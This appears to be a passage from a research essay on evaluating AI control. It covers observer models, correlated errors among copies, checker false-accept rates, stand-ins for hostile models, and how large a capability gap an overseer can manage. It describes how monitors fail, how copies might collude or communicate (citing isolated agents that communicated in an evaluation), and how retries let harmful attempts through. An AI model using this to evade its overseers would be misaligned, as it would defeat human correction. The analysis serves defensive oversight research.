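How much of the lead comes from shared weights is harder to determine. The observer beat the two outside models trained on the same data by 0.22 and 0.26, but those gaps probably overstate the benefit of shared weights. An outside model without this training scored 0.828, only 0.08 below the observer, so learning about Qwen's habits may have made the other two worse at the job. Shared weights are also not enough without training, because the original assistant scored lower than the untrained outside model when questioned directly.

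When the observer reasoned first, it scored 0.719 after the first stage of training and 0.823 after the second. The second score matched the 0.822 of GLM-5.3, a much larger outside monitor, but was well below the 0.907 that the observer reached without reasoning. The researchers suspect that most of this shortfall comes from the form of the answer. Without reasoning, they could read off the exact probability that the observer gave to each possible answer, which allows fine distinctions between cases. After reasoning, the observer had to write out a probability, and if it writes "90%" for many cases, it can't rank them. The researchers haven't tested this explanation, so the result is poor evidence that thinking longer harms judgement.

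Training the observer also made asking the assistant directly more effective, raising that method's score from 0.776 to 0.892, perhaps because some of the observer's skill at self-report carried over. If so, influence can probably also pass from the assistant to the observer, and an assistant with bad intentions might corrupt its observer. The researchers did not test models with hidden goals. They advise developers not to train the assistant on the observer's reports, since that could teach it to evade the observer.

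### What agreement between copies is worth

An overseer without a trained observer can ask several copies the same question and see whether they agree. If ten independent copies each give the same false answer 30% of the time, the probability that all ten give it is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million.

Real copies are seldom independent, because they have the same weights and therefore the same gaps in knowledge and the same motives. Let c be the chance that all the copies share a reason to mislead the overseer, in which case they all give the false answer. Otherwise, each independently gives that answer with probability f. The chance that n copies all give it is

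c + (1 − c) × fⁿ

With c at 10% and f at 30%, the risk is 37% for one copy, 18% for two, 12% for three and 10.2% for five. Ten copies bring it to 10.0005%, and no number of copies can bring it below 10%.

Copies may also share honest mistakes. If a model gets 30% of answers wrong, it may have a 30% chance of failing on each question, or it may always fail on the same 30% of questions. A developer who knows the right answers can tell which by asking two copies every question. Both will be wrong 9% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second. This test doesn't measure c, because a model with a reason to mislead might answer honestly whenever it suspects the questioner already knows the answer.

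Disagreement between copies is more informative than agreement, because if two copies give incompatible answers, at least one is wrong, whatever their motives. An overseer could also lower c by questioning models from different developers, but it would then lose any contribution that shared weights made to the observer's success.

Another use of copies is to request many attempts at a task and accept the first one that passes a check. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *The Organization of Inference*, note that finding a correct program among many attempts doesn't ensure that the system returns it, and that a checker's false acceptances can limit the benefit of trying again. Suppose that a share a of attempts are right, and that the checker accepts every right attempt and a share e of the wrong ones. The chance that an accepted attempt is right is

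a / [a + (1 − a) × e]

If 10% of attempts are right, and the checker accepts all of those and 10% of the wrong ones, an accepted attempt is right only 53% of the time. If the checker accepts only 1% of wrong attempts, that rises to 92%. More attempts raise the chance that at least one is accepted, but not the chance that an accepted attempt is right.

Repeated attempts are riskier still if the model is trying to get something harmful accepted. Suppose a checker misses 5% of harmful attempts. If the overseer rewinds the model after every rejection and lets it try again, the chance that a harmful attempt passes within 20 tries is 64%, assuming that each try is independent. This is true even if the model doesn't remember its failures.

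### Copies that communicate, and copies that work

None of these calculations holds if the copies can confer. In August 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found that supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation had communicated with one another. Copies that do this might agree on a story. They might also tell each other which tasks were tests, in which case the results about models with no memory would no longer apply.

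Copying also multiplies the supervised model's labour. A company that can run ten copies for questioning can run ten more for paid work, and has a commercial reason to. At 20 programs a day, one copy of the misaligned coding assistant would take 500 days to write its 10,000 programs, while 100 copies would take five. To keep up, a human overseer would have to read a hundred times as fast. A company could run a trained observer beside every copy, but the observers might all miss the same faults.

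## How evaluations set the resources of each side

A developer can use a control evaluation to find out how much copies, rewinding or extra thinking time would help an overseer. But the result depends on how much of each resource the evaluators give the two sides. If the overseer gets an hour per decision in the test but only a minute in deployment, the evaluators have tested a different system from the one the developer will use.

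An evaluation makes the system look safer than it is if the overseer has more resources in the test than it will have in use, and more dangerous than it is if the supervised model does.

| Choice | The system looks safer than it is if evaluators | The system looks more dangerous than it is if evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Who plays the overseer | use a more able or less busy reviewer than the one on duty | use a less able reviewer than the one on duty |
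| Who plays the supervised model | use a weaker model, or people who cannot match the real one | use people who are better than the model at finding ways to do harm |
| Thinking time | give the overseer more than it will have, or the model less | give the model more than it will have, or the overseer less |
| Number of attempts | let the overseer look again at work it will see only once in use | let the testers learn from failures that would have exposed a real model |
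| What each side knows | tell the overseer what kind of harm to expect | tell the testers about safeguards that the model could not discover |
| Restoring states | let the overseer undo actions that are permanent in use | let the testers return to a saved state after every failure |
| Memory shared by copies | separate copies that could communicate in use | let copies share notes that they could not share in use |
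| What counts as success | count every alarm as a catch and ignore false alarms | count harmless lapses as disasters |

Cautious evaluators prefer to overestimate the danger. For tests of whether people could misuse a model, Shah and colleagues suggest telling the testers everything about the safeguards, or loosening the safeguards, because a real attacker might put in much more effort than the testers. They also want the testers to be separate from the safeguards' designers, so that the two groups are less likely to share blind spots.

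Exaggerating the danger is harmful too, since a company may pay for safeguards it doesn't need or abandon a useful model. *How to evaluate control measures for LLM agents?*, a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) proposal by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, recommends matching the testers' powers to the capabilities of the model they are assessing.

### Time, attempts and information

Evaluations can easily give the supervised model too little thinking time, because standard tests limit how much a model can write. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the effect on cybersecurity tasks. It rates each model by the length of task the model has an 80% chance of completing, measured as the time a skilled person would need. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, one recent model's rating rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the most capable models'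 ratings rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. Older models gained less, so a limit that had little effect on their results may greatly understate what newer models can do.

Lyu and colleagues found the opposite when models repaired short programs. Extra computation helped the weakest model most. But their models could only use it to plan a single repair, while AISI's could try things and correct mistakes as they went. Giving both sides ten times as long may therefore narrow or widen the gap, depending partly on whether each side can check its own work.

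More thinking time doesn't always help. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave models far more tokens than usual on several tests. Scores rose by about 12 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, but by only 0.3 on a test of medical conversations. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) cites a comparison of AI agents in which higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most runs. It also notes that effort settings with the same name can work differently from one model to another. Evaluators who want to be generous to one side should therefore try several budgets and record the tokens used, rather than assume the highest setting is best.

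Extra attempts help a model more when it gets feedback on each one. McFadyen and colleagues found that letting models answer repeatedly on Humanity's Last Exam added 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points without it. Human testers who study every failure before trying again also get feedback, but a real model might have to succeed without any such practice.

Even the 9.3 points may be too high, because the researchers gave credit if any of a model's answers was right, although the model couldn't tell which one. When they counted only its first or last answer, results fell on most tests. The same problem arises if evaluators let an overseer give several verdicts and count only the best one. They should count the verdict the company would have acted on.

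Information can matter more than time or attempts. The monitors in *The Oversight Gap* averaged only 60.9% on the clearest evidence, but those that the researchers retested with one extra sentence, an instruction to check whether a value was the right kind for its field, scored 99.7% and 100%. Evaluators who know what the testers will attempt could easily write such a sentence, perhaps without noticing how much it reveals, but in deployment nobody may know what to write.

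The study also shows how to avoid blaming an overseer for failing when it wasn't given enough information. When the evidence contained no clue, every monitor did about as well as chance, which was the best possible result. Evaluators who know the best possible score can tell whether to improve the overseer or give it more evidence.

Evaluators need to test any limits on memory as well, because the supposedly isolated agents in OpenAI's evaluation were able to communicate.

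### What counts as a win

Redwood Research counts catching a model before a catastrophe as a win because it expects the company to then be much more likely to shut the model down until it has a solution. A test of the overseer doesn't check this assumption about the company. If an overseer catches 24% of harmful attempts but managers dismiss a quarter of those alarms as mistakes, the company stops only 18%.

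Counting what the overseer missed is also hard. AISI built a monitor to find cheating in its own evaluations and checked it against examples people found by hand. AISI treats the monitor's count as a lower bound because the monitor may miss some cases. The cases people found may also be easier to detect than the rest, so the monitor's miss rate on them could be lower than its overall miss rate. In a control evaluation, evaluators can avoid this problem by having testers record every harmful attempt, including those the overseer missed.

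### The problem of stand-ins

No one can yet test how people would oversee a model far beyond human ability, so researchers use stand-ins. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) follows the common approach of using the gap between a weaker and a stronger language model to represent the gap between people and superintelligence.

The gap between such a pair may be the right size but the wrong kind. A small model may lose track of a long document or not know a fact that the larger model knows. People understand what both models are doing, so they can see these failures and often fix them with better instructions. A future model might instead rely on ideas that no person has had. The evaluators would then understand it no better than the overseer does, and could not score the test. People and small models also have different weaknesses. Carro and colleagues, for example, found that debate improved the judgements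 of people but not those of small models.

"Sandwiching" studies human overseers directly. A non-expert supervises a model that is better than they are at some task, and an expert assesses the result. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) explains that success is measured by comparing the outcome with what expert supervision achieves, which serves as an approximate upper limit. This gives a realistic picture of a person supervising work they lack the expertise to do well themselves. But the method requires someone who can judge the answer, so it cannot cover models that surpass the experts.

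Evaluators also need a stand-in for the supervised model if they want to know what a more determined or more capable model would do. The podcast host Rob Wiblin describes an exercise in which a person spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile model, at a time when models were very bad at key parts of the task.

A human tester who is more capable than the model makes the system look more dangerous than it is. As models improve, the error reverses, because human testers cannot show what a more capable model would find. The same team running the same test could be too pessimistic one year and too optimistic the next, and the results would not reveal the change. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which drew on a recent exercise of this kind, METR judged that AI agents inside the leading companies could plausibly start small unauthorised operations but could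 not make them very hard to stop. It expected this to change substantially within months.

Shah and colleagues assume that general ability won't jump suddenly as developers add computing power and research effort. Each new model should then be close enough to the last that developers who test as they go can notice when an assumption has failed. Evaluators could check stand-ins in the same way, by using tests on older pairs to predict how a new model will do and then checking the prediction. A run of good predictions would support using stand-ins for the next small step in ability, but would be much weaker evidence for a large one.

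### A common unit

To compare an hour of thinking time with ten copies or a useful hint, evaluators need a common scale. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines a "capability-control gap" as an AI system's capabilities minus society's capacity to control them. It warns that the subtraction makes sense only if both quantities are measured on a common scale, which nobody has calibrated. Rescaling two unrelated scores to run from 0 to 1 would not make them comparable.

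Within a single game, the results themselves can provide a scale. As an illustration rather than an established standard, suppose evaluators express every resource in Elo points. If the overseer succeeds with probability p₀ without a resource and p₁ with it, the resource is worth

400 × log₁₀ { [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ / (1 − p₀)] }

A resource that raises success from 9% to 24% multiplies the odds of success by about 3.2. The base-10 logarithm of 3.2 is about 0.5, so at 400 points per tenfold increase in odds, the resource is worth about 200 points.

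The extra capability gap that a resource can offset equals the resource's value in points divided by the slope of the supervised model's rating. With a slope of 0.5, a resource worth 200 points makes up for 400 points of general ability.

The unit works poorly near 0% and 100%. By this formula, an increase from 60.9% to 99.7% equals about 930 points, while an increase from 99.7% to 100% equals infinitely many. The unit is also misleading when an overseer could do well by guessing. Because the value comes from one game at one capability gap, evaluators would have to measure it again for other games or gaps.

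### A test with four conditions

Suppose evaluators want to measure how much thinking time and copies each help an overseer. They keep the tasks, the supervised model and its resources the same, and change only the overseer. In the two conditions with copies, ten instances of the overseer review the work separately and the evaluators combine their ratings. The success rates below are invented.

| Condition | Total computation | Waiting time | Success rate | Value over baseline |
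|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 1 | 9% | 0 |
| Ten times the thinking time | 10 | 10 | 24% | 200 points |
| Ten copies | 10 | 1 | 15% | 100 points |
| Both | 100 | 10 | 36% | 300 points |

Comparing the baseline with ten times the thinking time shows whether more time still helps the overseer. If the success rate doesn't rise, the overseer has probably reached its plateau, and the company should look for better information or a better overseer. Comparing the baseline with ten copies shows how much the overseer's mistakes vary from one reading to the next. If every copy misses the same things, ten copies will catch no more than one does.

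Giving the overseer ten times the thinking time takes about as much compute as running ten copies of it, but the supervised model has to wait longer. For this reason, *Parallel-Probe* (2026) reports both the total number of tokens and the number in the longest sequence that a model has to write one after another. If the two conditions succeeded equally often, a company would choose the copies because they finish sooner.

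Existing results suggest that the choice between more copies and more thinking time should depend on the task. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that on competition mathematics, a majority vote among separate attempts beat a series of attempts that built on one another. McFadyen and colleagues found that separate attempts helped most on self-contained questions and least on tasks where a model works step by step in a computer environment. An overseer that reads a short report may therefore gain more from copies, while one that investigates a large program may need a single long attempt.

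The fourth condition shows whether the advantages add up. With R for the overseer's rating in each condition, the evaluators calculate

interaction = R_both − R_time − R_copies + R_baseline

In the table, the interaction is zero, so each resource adds the same amount with or without the other. If the overseer with both resources won 24% of the time, the interaction would be −100 points, and the copies would not have helped an overseer that already had extra thinking time. If it won 50% of the time, the interaction would be +100 points, which might happen if the copies could do nothing useful without the extra time.

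Whether two resources together give more than the sum of their separate gains depends on the scale. One resource adds 15 percentage points to the overseer's 9% and the other adds 6, for a total of 30%. Adding the same gains in Elo points gives 36%. A result of 33% would therefore be more than the sum in percentage points but less than the sum in Elo points. Evaluators should choose the scale before they see the results. Lyu and colleagues used percentage points when they found that resources overlapped.

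The evaluators must also decide how to combine the ten verdicts. If each copy independently catches 9% of harmful actions, a majority vote will catch fewer than 1 in 10,000 of them, while a rule that needs only one alarm will catch 61%. But if each copy also independently raises a false alarm on 2% of honest work, the one-alarm rule will do so on 18%. For a fair comparison, the evaluators should set the threshold in each condition so that all conditions have the same false alarm rate.

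Real copies would fall well short of 61%. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

k / [1 + (k − 1) × φ]

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With φ at 0.39, nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent judges would almost never all be wrong. Even when they agreed unanimously, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Some of the items were ambiguous, but Kohli found that difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall.

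Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, extended the panel to 32 models and found, by the same kind of measure, that it was still worth only about two independent votes. Copies of a single overseer are probably more alike than models from different companies. If the copies' errors had a correlation of 0.8, ten copies would be worth 1.2 independent votes.

Choosing models that differ from one another helps a little. Li and colleagues replaced at most two members of a small panel, which made its errors 25% to 56% more diverse on their measure and slightly improved its accuracy. The removed models were among the most accurate, but their errors overlapped. An AI company has fewer models to choose from, since it must have reason to trust every member of the panel.

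Measuring an interaction takes many runs. With 100 runs in each condition and success rates like those in the table, the margin of error is about 190 points either way, so the evaluators could not distinguish full overlap from none. They would need about 1,400 runs per condition to bring the margin down to 50 points. Using the same tasks in every condition should reduce the number of runs needed.

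Evaluators should also repeat the test with stronger supervised models. If ten times the thinking time gives the overseer 200 points against a slightly stronger model but only 20 against a much stronger one, most of the advantage is gone when the overseer needs it most.

### How large a gap an overseer can manage

Redwood Research expects control to work only while the gap in particular skills is small enough. A model can be far better than people at Go without causing trouble. The danger comes when a model can do something in an area such as hacking or persuasion that a team of people could not do, or could not understand, even with months of work and good tools. Safeguards would then probably fail, and the evaluation might fail too, because the testers could not estimate what the model could do.

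Redwood hopes that companies can get most of the benefit of AI before that point. Suppose a company needs three months to set up its safeguards, followed by research that would take people 30 years. With a model that makes the research 30 times faster, the company finishes in 15 months. With one that makes it 3,000 times faster, the company still needs a little over three months, because the safeguards take just as long to set up. The reduction is only about a year, even though the faster model is far more dangerous.

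The gap depends on both the best trusted model and the strongest model. Redwood assumes that GPT-4 is not scheming, and says it would be much more pessimistic if every model smarter than GPT-3 were secretly cooperating against people. The strongest models are now far ahead of GPT-4, so a company that trusted nothing newer would face a much wider gap than the one Redwood had in mind. The case for control therefore increasingly depends on finding reasons to trust later models. Korbak and colleagues expect that a convincing argument for controlling superintelligent agents will require research breakthroughs.

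Other writers argue that a very wide gap may matter less than it seems, because physics and missing information limit what any intelligence can do. Their main example is chaos, in which tiny uncertainties grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every τ days, the forecast stays useful for about

τ × log₂(largest acceptable error ÷ starting error)

days. When errors double daily, measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times more precisely buys only ten more days. No amount of intelligence removes the need for those measurements. If human behaviour is partly chaotic, even a superintelligence might be unable to predict how a particular person will respond to a long campaign of manipulation. A limit like this would give the supervised model an upper plateau.

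Critics reply that achieving something doesn't require predicting it far in advance. People can build houses that keep out the rain without forecasting the weather a month ahead. A good pinball player can't predict a whole game, but keeps the ball where the next shot is under control. Similarly, a model that can observe and act continuously may need to predict only a short way ahead. This suggests that an overseer could tighten the limits by restricting how often the model observes and acts, since small corrections can't control a chaotic system if they are too infrequent.

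A limit may also be too high to help. A billion copies of a very able person, each thinking 100 times faster than normal, wouldn't violate the laws of physics, but no human overseer could keep up with them. The best examples of low limits come from chaotic systems such as the weather, whereas engineers build computers to behave predictably. The argument from chaos is therefore least reassuring about hacking, one of the skills that worries Redwood most.
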